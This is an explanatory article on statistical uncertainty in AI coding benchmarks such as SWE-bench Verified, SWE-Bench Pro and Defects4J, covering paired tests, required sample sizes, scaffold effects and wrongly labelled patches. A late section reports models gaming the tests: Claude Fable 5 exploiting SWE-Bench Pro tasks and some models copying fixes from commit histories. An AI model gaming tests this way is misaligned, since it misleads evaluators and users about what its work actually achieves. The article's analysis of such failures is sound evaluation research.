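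Some of those disagreements are probably luck, since each entry attempted each defect once. Together, the top ten entries fixed 449 different defects, 53 more than the best single entry. But ten runs of one system would also fix more defects in total than one run, so not all of the extra 53 are evidence that the systems have different strengths.

### The smallest gap that Verified can detect

The median of 61 discordant defects is 12.2% of the benchmark. For a small gap, this share is almost exactly the variance of the paired difference on one defect, so the minimum detectable gap at 80% power is

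(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.122 / 500) = 4.4 points

or 22 defects. The median gap between neighbours is 0.2 points, and the whole first tier spans only 2.8. Without the overlap, the benchmark would be even less sensitive. Two entries with repair rates of 75% and unrelated successes would disagree on 37.5% of defects, and the detectable gap would be 7.7 points.

With one run per defect, the discordant counts already include run-to-run variation, although Liu and colleagues describe it as something their tests omit. Repeated runs would still help by giving the tests more power. If nearly all the disagreement between two entries were due to chance, as it was between the two training runs that Wang compared, five runs of each entry would cut the detectable gap to about two points, which is still ten times the median gap.

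Running every entry five times would also be expensive. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, note that one full evaluation of an agent can cost more than $2,000. They developed a cheaper method that predicts a new system's score from a few tasks, using earlier systems' results and records of how those systems worked. With 20 tasks from Verified, its average error was 3.4 to 4.3 points, depending on how they chose the tasks. The method can place a new system roughly, but its error is larger than the spread of the first tier.

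### Deleting defects that everyone fixes

Dropping the defects on which the leaders agree did not help to separate them when Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on only the 209 defects that distinguish the top twenty. The spread of scores more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the number of separable neighbours stayed at zero.

McNemar's test uses only the defects on which two entries disagree, so deleting the others adds no evidence. Deletion multiplies the gap and its standard error by the same factor, here 500/209, or about 2.4, so small differences only look more important.

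Three pairs of neighbouring entries changed places. All three must involve entries ranked 21st to 30th, because only those entries can disagree on the deleted defects. Measured in defects rather than points, the spread shrank from 44 to 39. Deleting defects saves money on running the models, but here it also discarded a little information about the lower entries.

### How large would the benchmark have to be?

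Liu and colleagues give two answers, 26,000 defects and 734,000. The smaller number comes from asking how many times larger the benchmark would have to be for an observed lead to reach significance, if the discordant defects kept occurring and splitting at the same rates:

multiplier = 1.96² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

Liu and colleagues calculated the multiplier for the ten leading pairs of neighbours, leaving out two tied pairs, for which no finite number of defects would be enough. The median multiplier was 52, which corresponds to 54 discordant defects split 28 to 26. At that multiplier, a benchmark of 500 defects would need 26,000.

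The larger number is the size needed to detect a gap of one defect in 500 with 80% power, if each entry had its own independent sample of defects. The two answers differ by a factor of about 28, which comes from three changes in the assumptions:

| Assumption | 26,000 defects | 734,000 defects | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.4 points | 0.2 points | 4 times |
| Power | about 50% | 80% | 2.0 times |
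| Variance on one defect | 0.108 (paired) | 0.374 (independent) | 3.5 times |

Neither 26,000 nor 734,000 defects is a good target for a benchmark maker. Testing on 26,000 would give only an even chance of a significant result, and the calculation behind 734,000 doesn't account for all entries attempting the same defects. A paired comparison with 80% power would need about 53,000 defects to detect a gap of 0.4 points, and about 240,000 to detect a gap of 0.2 points at the median level of disagreement. All of these numbers are far more than anyone could collect. However, a buyer who picks the worse of two entries 0.2 points apart loses only one repair per 500 defects.

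As a remedy, Liu and colleagues recommend adding defects on which the leaders disagree and the disagreements lean one way. If the discordant defects split 60 to 40 instead of 28 to 26, about 900 defects would be enough. Fewer are needed because this assumes a bigger difference between the entries, a true gap of 2.2 points at the same rate of disagreement. But accepting new defects because they favour one entry decides the winner in advance. Adding harder defects, chosen without looking at which entry fixes them, avoids this problem and may still reveal a larger gap.

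### The same model in different scaffolds

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, appears on the Verified leaderboard with nine scaffolds. The weakest combination fixed 168 defects and the strongest fixed 317, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. Scores for Claude Sonnet 4 vary by 19.8 points across eight scaffolds, and those for GPT-4o vary by 15.6 points across six. The top thirty entries span only 8.8 points, so treating the leaderboard as a ranking of models can easily mislead readers.

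Luck can't explain a range of 29.8 points, since ten runs of one unchanged system never differed by more than 6.0 points in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues. But the range doesn't cleanly measure what a scaffold contributes, because different teams submitted these entries at different times and with different amounts of effort, and it includes the worst of the nine scaffolds.

The name of a scaffold doesn't identify it precisely either. Five combinations of scaffold and model appear more than once, and their repeat submissions differ by a median of 27 defects fixed. The company EPAM submitted its AI/Run scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and those submissions fixed 198, 277 and 314 defects. Such comparisons are hard to make because only 61 of the leaderboard's 134 entries name a single model in a usable form.

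Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula in which each score is the sum of a constant, a scaffold effect and a model effect. The estimated effects spanned 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 for models, and the formula explained 98.9% of the variation. A close fit was almost guaranteed, because the formula has 16 adjustable numbers and only 20 scores to fit.

A more useful question is whether the best scaffold depends on the model. For two scaffolds and two models, the relevant quantity is

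interaction = (first scaffold's lead with model 1) − (first scaffold's lead with model 2)

AI/Run repairs 95 more defects than another scaffold, SWE-agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4, so the interaction between scaffold and model is 44 defects. The order of AI/Run and a third scaffold, Agentless, reverses between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the difference between them changes by 75.5 defects. Liu and colleagues tested nine such interactions with a paired bootstrap over the defects and found six significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

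The bootstrap accounts for uncertainty from the choice of defects, but not from changes a team makes to its scaffold between submissions. AI/Run's score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an average of three submissions whose scores differ by up to 116 defects, so an interaction of 44 defects could depend on which of the three is used. There is strong evidence that these submissions don't fit a simple ranking of scaffolds, but weaker evidence that the scaffolds themselves would behave this way in a controlled trial.

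Controlled comparisons are uncommon. Kapoor and colleagues found that, before their own project, only two of their nine benchmarks had results for at least four of their models in the same scaffold. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, uses the same scaffold for every model on a newer benchmark in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This removes one source of unfairness, but a single scaffold may still suit some models better than others, so a company choosing a model should test the candidates in the scaffold it plans to use.

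### A lead of two bugs on Defects4J

Many papers on program repair report totals without a significance test, but readers can sometimes calculate one from the totals. Sun and colleagues gave four open models up to 200 attempts at each bug and told them which function contained it. Two of the researchers then inspected every patch that passed the tests and counted a bug as fixed if at least one patch was equivalent to the developers' fix.

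On 255 bugs from Defects4J 1.2, DeepSeek-Coder fixed 44 and StarCoder fixed 42. The exact p-value would be lowest, at 0.5, if DeepSeek-Coder fixed every bug StarCoder did and two more, so the result is no evidence that DeepSeek-Coder is better. If a patch only had to pass the tests, as on SWE-bench, StarCoder would have led by 69 to 63.

DeepSeek-Coder had a larger lead over StarCoder on the 228 bugs from version 2.0, fixing 50 to StarCoder's 44. For this set, the paper also reports how many bugs each of the four models was alone in fixing, including 19 for DeepSeek-Coder and 10 for StarCoder. DeepSeek-Coder therefore fixed at least 19 bugs that StarCoder missed, and since its lead was six, StarCoder must have fixed at least 13 that DeepSeek-Coder missed. A 19–13 split has an exact p-value of 0.38, and every other split that fits the totals has a higher one. With the two sets of bugs combined,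 the p-value is at least 0.23.

Other conclusions in the same study are much better supported. CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training on code, fixed 40 of the 255 bugs, while the general-purpose LLaMA-2, with 13 billion parameters, fixed 19. Even if the two had no fixes in common, the p-value would be about 0.009. On 563 Java bugs from programming contests, DeepSeek-Coder fixed 127 and StarCoder fixed 75, a difference that is significant at the 0.001 level however many fixes the two models share.

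### What laboratories report in late 2026

The newest entries in the SWE-bench audit date from 2025, and the best of them fixed 79.2% of the defects in Verified. Laboratories have since reported much higher scores of their own. R&D World (2026) used Anthropic's published documents to list scores of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

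At these levels, a reader can put a limit on the uncertainty without the results for each defect. Two models can disagree only on defects that at least one of them misses, so the variance of the paired difference is at most the sum of their failure rates. For Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, that is 0.050 + 0.114 = 0.164, and the standard error of the gap is at most

√(0.164 / 500) = 1.8 points

The gap of 6.4 points is at least 3.5 standard errors, which is clear evidence of a difference on defects like these. Mythos 5 leads Mythos Preview by 1.6 points, with a standard error of up to 1.5, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which of the two is better.

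The half-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is far too small to detect with 500 defects, but Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card, attributes Fable 5's slightly lower scores to its safeguards, which pass some tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic averaged its scores over five trials, which reduces run-to-run noise. For rival companies' models, it used their published figures instead of running the models again, so comparisons across companies can still mix different scaffolds and settings.

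Laboratories have largely stopped including Verified in the comparisons they publish. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reported that the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and withdrew its recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

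Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, still has a section on SWE-bench Pro and two other SWE-bench variants, but none on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November, has no SWE-bench results and instead lists two newer coding benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. The coding table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, also omits SWE-bench.

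Neither table gives confidence intervals, even where the gaps are tiny. On the DeepSWE benchmark, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8%, Claude Opus 5 at 73.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7%. If pairs of these models differ on whether they solve a task as often as neighbouring models on Verified do, detecting the 1.4 points between the first and the last would take about 4,900 tasks, more than twice the size of the full SWE-bench. Detecting the 0.3 points between the first two would take over 100,000. Larger gaps in the same table, such as GPT-6 Astra's 57.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, are more convincing.

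Intervals would also help readers of Anthropic's table, where Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.7 points on one coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, and trails it by 3.2 on the other, FrontierSWE v2. The models may have different strengths, or one or both of the leads may be due to chance.

OpenAI adds that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much computation a model spends on a task. Taking the best of several settings biases each score upward (the winner's curse), and the bias may be larger for models tested at more settings. Anthropic's table mostly shows each model at its highest available setting, a rule that doesn't depend on the results and so avoids most of this bias. In its September system card, Anthropic describes one small difference in factual accuracy as within error bars, so it does calculate them for some evaluations. Anthropic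 published Miller's advice to print the standard error under each score, but neither company does this in its table.

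## What if some patches are wrongly marked as correct or incorrect?

Every interval and test so far assumes that the benchmark labels each patch correctly. Suppose that three of the 11 defects that only A fixed have weak tests, and that A's patches for them are wrong. Then A alone fixed eight defects and B alone fixed three, so A's real lead is 12.5 points instead of 20, and the exact p-value is 0.23. The bootstrap interval is still 2.5 to 37.5 points, because resampling copies the wrong labels along with the defects. With 4,000 defects in the same proportions, the interval would be more misleading, because it would run from 18.3 to 21.7 points and exclude the real lead of 12.5.

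### How a patch gets the wrong label

Researchers in program repair call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, and correct only if it fixes the defect. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task in SWE-bench Verified that involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

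Tests can also reject correct patches. The tests for one Pylint defect import a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI audited 138 defects in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not fix consistently and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required unstated details like this name, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that was missing from the description. These shares don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose defects that models often failed to fix.

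A fault in the test system can cause a correct patch to be marked as incorrect. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a correct patch has to update a settings file that the tests also use. Once a patch had done so, the grading program could not make its own change to the file and recorded a failure. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, traced 44 failed runs by two models to conflicts like this. Grading software can also mark incorrect patches as correct. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that SWE-bench's program for reading test logs misread test names when an entry ran over two lines. Correcting this and similar faults turned 79 recorded passes on SWE-bench Verified into failures. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that SWE-bench's validation skips test files that the developers' fix did not modify, which inflates scores.

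### When the errors cancel between two models

If two models submit the same patch, a wrong label affects both equally and leaves the gap unchanged. For different patches, the outcome depends on two error rates. Let f be the share of a model's correct patches that the benchmark fails, and g the share of its wrong patches that the benchmark passes. A model with true repair rate p then has, on average,

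recorded repair rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

If both models have the same f and g, subtracting one rate from the other gives

recorded gap = true gap × (1 − f − g)

If the error rates are the same for both models, they therefore shrink the gap but don't reverse it, as long as f and g add up to less than 1. With f at 5% and g at 20%, a true gap of 20 points appears as 15.

*CodeAssay*, a benchmark of Python programming tasks, fits this pattern well. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) corrected the descriptions and tests of 135 of its tasks, then regraded 1,890 stored programs. The new tests failed 83 programs that had passed and passed 87 that had failed. The average score rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst of seven models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 points. If the new labels are right, the old tests had passed half of the wrong programs and failed 5% of the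 correct ones. If those error rates were the same for every model, they would shrink a gap of 23.7 points to about 11, so most of the change can be explained without any bias towards particular models.

Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can create a gap between models or reverse one. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) found a large difference in error rates in an archive of Defects4J patches. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and such a copy should pass. On 51 defects for which both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA, an open model trained for program repair, produced copies, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies and 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's as failing. With each defect weighted equally, the difference was 27.5 points, with a bootstrap interval of 18.2 to 37.5. If the 33.5% and 2.5% rates applied to all correct patches, two models that each fix half of the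 defects would score about 33% and 49%.

Most of these failures came from the test system. Nafis re-ran 80 failed copies from the archive, and 68 of the 71 that gave a clear result passed. Other recorded failures were much more reliable. In a random sample from the five model configurations with the most failed copies, 147 of 152 failed again. Correcting the copies' labels did not reverse any of the 23 comparisons in the original RepairLLaMA paper, but on a second benchmark GPT-4's lead fell from seven defects to three.

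### Stronger tests reorder SWE-bench

*UTBoost* used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. They found 36 defects with inadequate tests. The new tests and the corrected log reader revealed 345 patches that had wrongly passed, 176 on SWE-bench Lite and 169 on Verified. The corrections changed the positions of 18 of 44 entries on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. Amazon Q had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%, but seven of Amazon Q's patches and three of devlo's were wrong, which left them tied at 53.6%. Amazon Q's original lead was only four defects, which would not be significant on an exact test however the two entries' successes overlapped.

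*SWE-ABS* used a more aggressive method, in which a language model wrote faulty variants of the developers' fixes that still passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed from the top thirty entries on Verified. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The second entry took the lead, though its score also fell, from 77.4% to 65.4%.

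All thirty entries changed position, but this is weak evidence that the old tests favoured particular systems, because adjacent entries on Verified are typically one defect apart and almost any change to the labels will reorder them. The size of the losses is more informative. The leader lost 83 passes and the runner-up lost 60. An exact test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.07 if the two lost passes on entirely different defects, and a lower one if any of the defects were the same. Some of the difference is probably the winner's curse, since an entry is more likely to rank first if weak tests have passed unusually many of its wrong patches.

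Some of the new tests were also wrong. A manual check found that the tests for 53 of the 500 defects required details specific to the developers' fix, and Yu, Cao and colleagues corrected them. Without those 53 defects, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, and the correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.86, compared with 0.82 when the corrected tests are included.

### What the audits of 2026 found

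The number and kind of errors that an audit finds depend heavily on where the auditors look. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In 403 of them, the main fault could make a correct patch fail, and in 56 it gave away part of the answer or let an incomplete patch pass. These counts don't show how many scores were wrong, because 223 of the tasks needed changes only to their grading files. On the 642 remaining tasks, eleven systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4%.

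Many of these faults affected every system alike. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with corrected instructions, 18 of which every system had failed in their earlier runs. A task that every system fails adds nothing to the gap between two models' scores, although a fair version might have shown a difference.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents supervised by researchers counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers counted 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

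*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked only for patches wrongly marked as correct. An AI agent compared each passing patch with the task description and wrote tests for requirements that the patch seemed to violate. The study kept a test only if the reference solution passed it, and a second agent rejected tests for anything the description didn't require. Of 4,487 passing runs on five coding benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement. Counting these runs as failures lowers the success rate over all 8,862 runs from 50.6% to 33.2%. The standard is strict, because one mishandled input is enough to reject a patch. The corrected rate may also be too low because it leaves out correct patches that the original tests rejected.

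Patches wrongly marked as correct can strongly favour one model. Luo and colleagues examined SWE-Bench Pro tasks that several Anthropic models had passed. They confirmed that Claude Fable 5 had exploited the benchmark on 73% of 49 tasks, compared with 24% for the older Opus 4.7. The later Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, and on 12 of those 13, Fable 5's pass was a confirmed exploit. A comparison based on the recorded passes would have counted those 12 exploits as evidence that Fable 5 was better. Luo and colleagues caution that the models' set-ups differed, so the rates may not reflect the models alone.

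Unfair tests can also favour a model that was trained on the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in a later version. A model without that information could write a reasonable fix and still fail the tests.

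### The decision interval

Reviewing every patch is slow, and many patches that pass the tests never get a reliable label. Nafis proposes calculating a decision interval, which is the full range of the gap between two techniques over every possible value of the unknown labels. If the interval excludes zero, the comparison is decided, because the same technique wins whatever the unknown labels are. Otherwise, the comparison is open.

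Nafis illustrates this with four defects and two repair techniques, here called X and Y:

| Defect | X's patch | Y's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | wrong |
| 2 | same as Y's | same as X's |
| 3 | unknown | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | unknown |

Let x be 1 if X's unknown patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and define y in the same way for Y's. The second defect cancels, which leaves

gap = (1 + x − y) / 4

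The gap is smallest when x is 0 and y is 1, and largest when x is 1 and y is 0. The decision interval is therefore 0 to 50 points. It includes zero, so the comparison is unresolved.

Evaluators often count every unknown patch as wrong, but this can hide the uncertainty. Without the first defect, the gap would be (x − y)/3. The techniques tie if both unknown patches are counted as wrong or both as correct, but either technique could be ahead by 33 points if only its patch is correct.

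The general formula gives each patch a weight d. This is the probability that X proposes the patch minus the probability that Y does, divided by the number of defects. With y now standing for any patch's label, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong,

lower end = sum of d × y over known patches + sum of min(0, d) over unknown patches

upper end = sum of d × y over known patches + sum of max(0, d) over unknown patches

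### Why more tests cannot settle some comparisons

Testing can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is correct, because a patch that passes might still fail on some other input. Testing can therefore change an unknown label only to "wrong".

In the four-defect example, if a test shows that Y's unknown patch is incorrect, the interval narrows to 25 to 50 points and X wins the comparison. If a test shows only that X's unknown patch is incorrect, the interval narrows to 0 to 25 points, so a tie is still possible. If there is time to test only one patch, it should be Y's.

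Without the first defect, testing alone cannot show that either X or Y is better. If tests refute both unknown patches, the result is a tie, and if they refute only one, a tie is still possible. Showing that X is better would require establishing that X's patch is correct, for instance by reviewing it, and that Y's is wrong.

Each refuted patch moves the decision interval towards the gap that would result if every unknown patch were wrong. If that gap is zero, testing can never decide the comparison. Researchers can calculate the gap from the known labels before running any tests.

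### Sixteen comparisons on Defects4J

Nafis applied the method to the Defects4J archive, which has 55,466 different patches from 14 model configurations for 488 defects. Only 2,171 patches, or 3.9%, had no label. Nafis compared a learned selector, a statistical model that estimates which patch is most likely to be correct, with 16 other ways of choosing one patch per defect from this pool.

The archived labels decided 12 of the 16 comparisons, all in the selector's favour. The four open ones were against its closest rivals:

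| Rival to the selector | Gap if unknown patches count as wrong (points) | Decision interval, archived labels | Decision interval, all evidence | Wrong labels needed to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own first two stages | 1.02 | 0.00 to 1.43 | 0.41 to 0.61 | 2 |
| A single-stage version | 1.84 | 0.00 to 2.25 | 0.41 to 0.82 | 2 |
| A version that ignores which model wrote the patch | 3.11 | −1.57 to 4.34 | 1.84 to 3.28 | 9 |
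| First choice of the best configuration | 0.00 | −1.23 to 2.25 | 1.23 to 1.64 | 6 |

A paper that counted unlabelled patches as wrong would have reported three wins that the archive did not support, although later evidence confirmed them.

Nafis then settled two more comparisons by re-running patches and generating new tests, which took 34.7 hours of computing. Human review settled a third. Testing could not settle the comparison with the best configuration, because the gap was zero if all unknown patches were wrong. Nafis settled it in less than an hour by re-running failed copies of the developers' fixes, which showed that some patches recorded as failures were correct.

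A few wrong labels could change the last four decisions. Each wrong label moves the gap by at most 1/488, or 0.2 percentage points, so two can erase a lead of 0.41 points. It would take between 29 and 64 wrong labels, depending on the decision, to reopen each of the other twelve.

A decided comparison can still be far from statistically significant. A lead of 0.41 to 0.61 points is only two or three defects, which is too few for an exact test to find a significant difference. The selector's success also didn't carry over to the 89 Java defects of RepairBench, where it lost to the simple rule of choosing the patch that the models had generated most often (decision interval −8.4 to −2.3 points).

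### Combining label uncertainty with sampling uncertainty

The decision interval keeps the defects fixed and varies the unknown labels, while the bootstrap keeps the labels fixed and varies the defects. Guido Imbens and Charles Manski published a method in 2004 that can combine the two. The researcher resamples the defects, recalculates both ends of the decision interval each time, and uses the results to estimate a standard error for each end. The combined interval runs

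from lower end − c × its standard error to upper end + c × its standard error

For 95% coverage, c is 1.96 when no labels are unknown. It falls towards 1.64 as the decision interval becomes wide compared with the standard errors, because the true gap can then be close to only one end of the interval.

Suppose nobody has reviewed A's three doubtful patches or one of B's three solo fixes, and all the other labels are certain. The split could be anything from 8–3 to 11–2, so the decision interval is 12.5 to 22.5 points, and A did better on these 40 defects whatever the four labels are. With standard errors of 8.1 and 8.3 points at the two ends and c of about 1.67, the combined interval is about −1 to 36 points. This includes zero, so the comparison is still undecided for the wider population.

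Nafis calculated a combined interval for the selector's lead over a simple rule based on the order in which the models had generated their patches, retraining the selector on each of 2,000 resamples of the defects. The 95% interval was 3.4 to 14.1 points. In four of five simulated scenarios, the method's coverage was between 93.1% and 93.5%, slightly below the intended 95%. Nafis therefore bases the paper's conclusions on the decision intervals and uses the bootstrap only as support. The decision intervals are enough for claims about these 488 defects, but claims about other defects need the combined interval.

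Even the combined interval assumes that every label treated as known is correct. If four more labels were wrong, all in A's favour, A's lead over B would shrink from 8–3 to 4–3. A report should therefore identify which labels came from tests alone and state how many would have to be wrong to change the winner.
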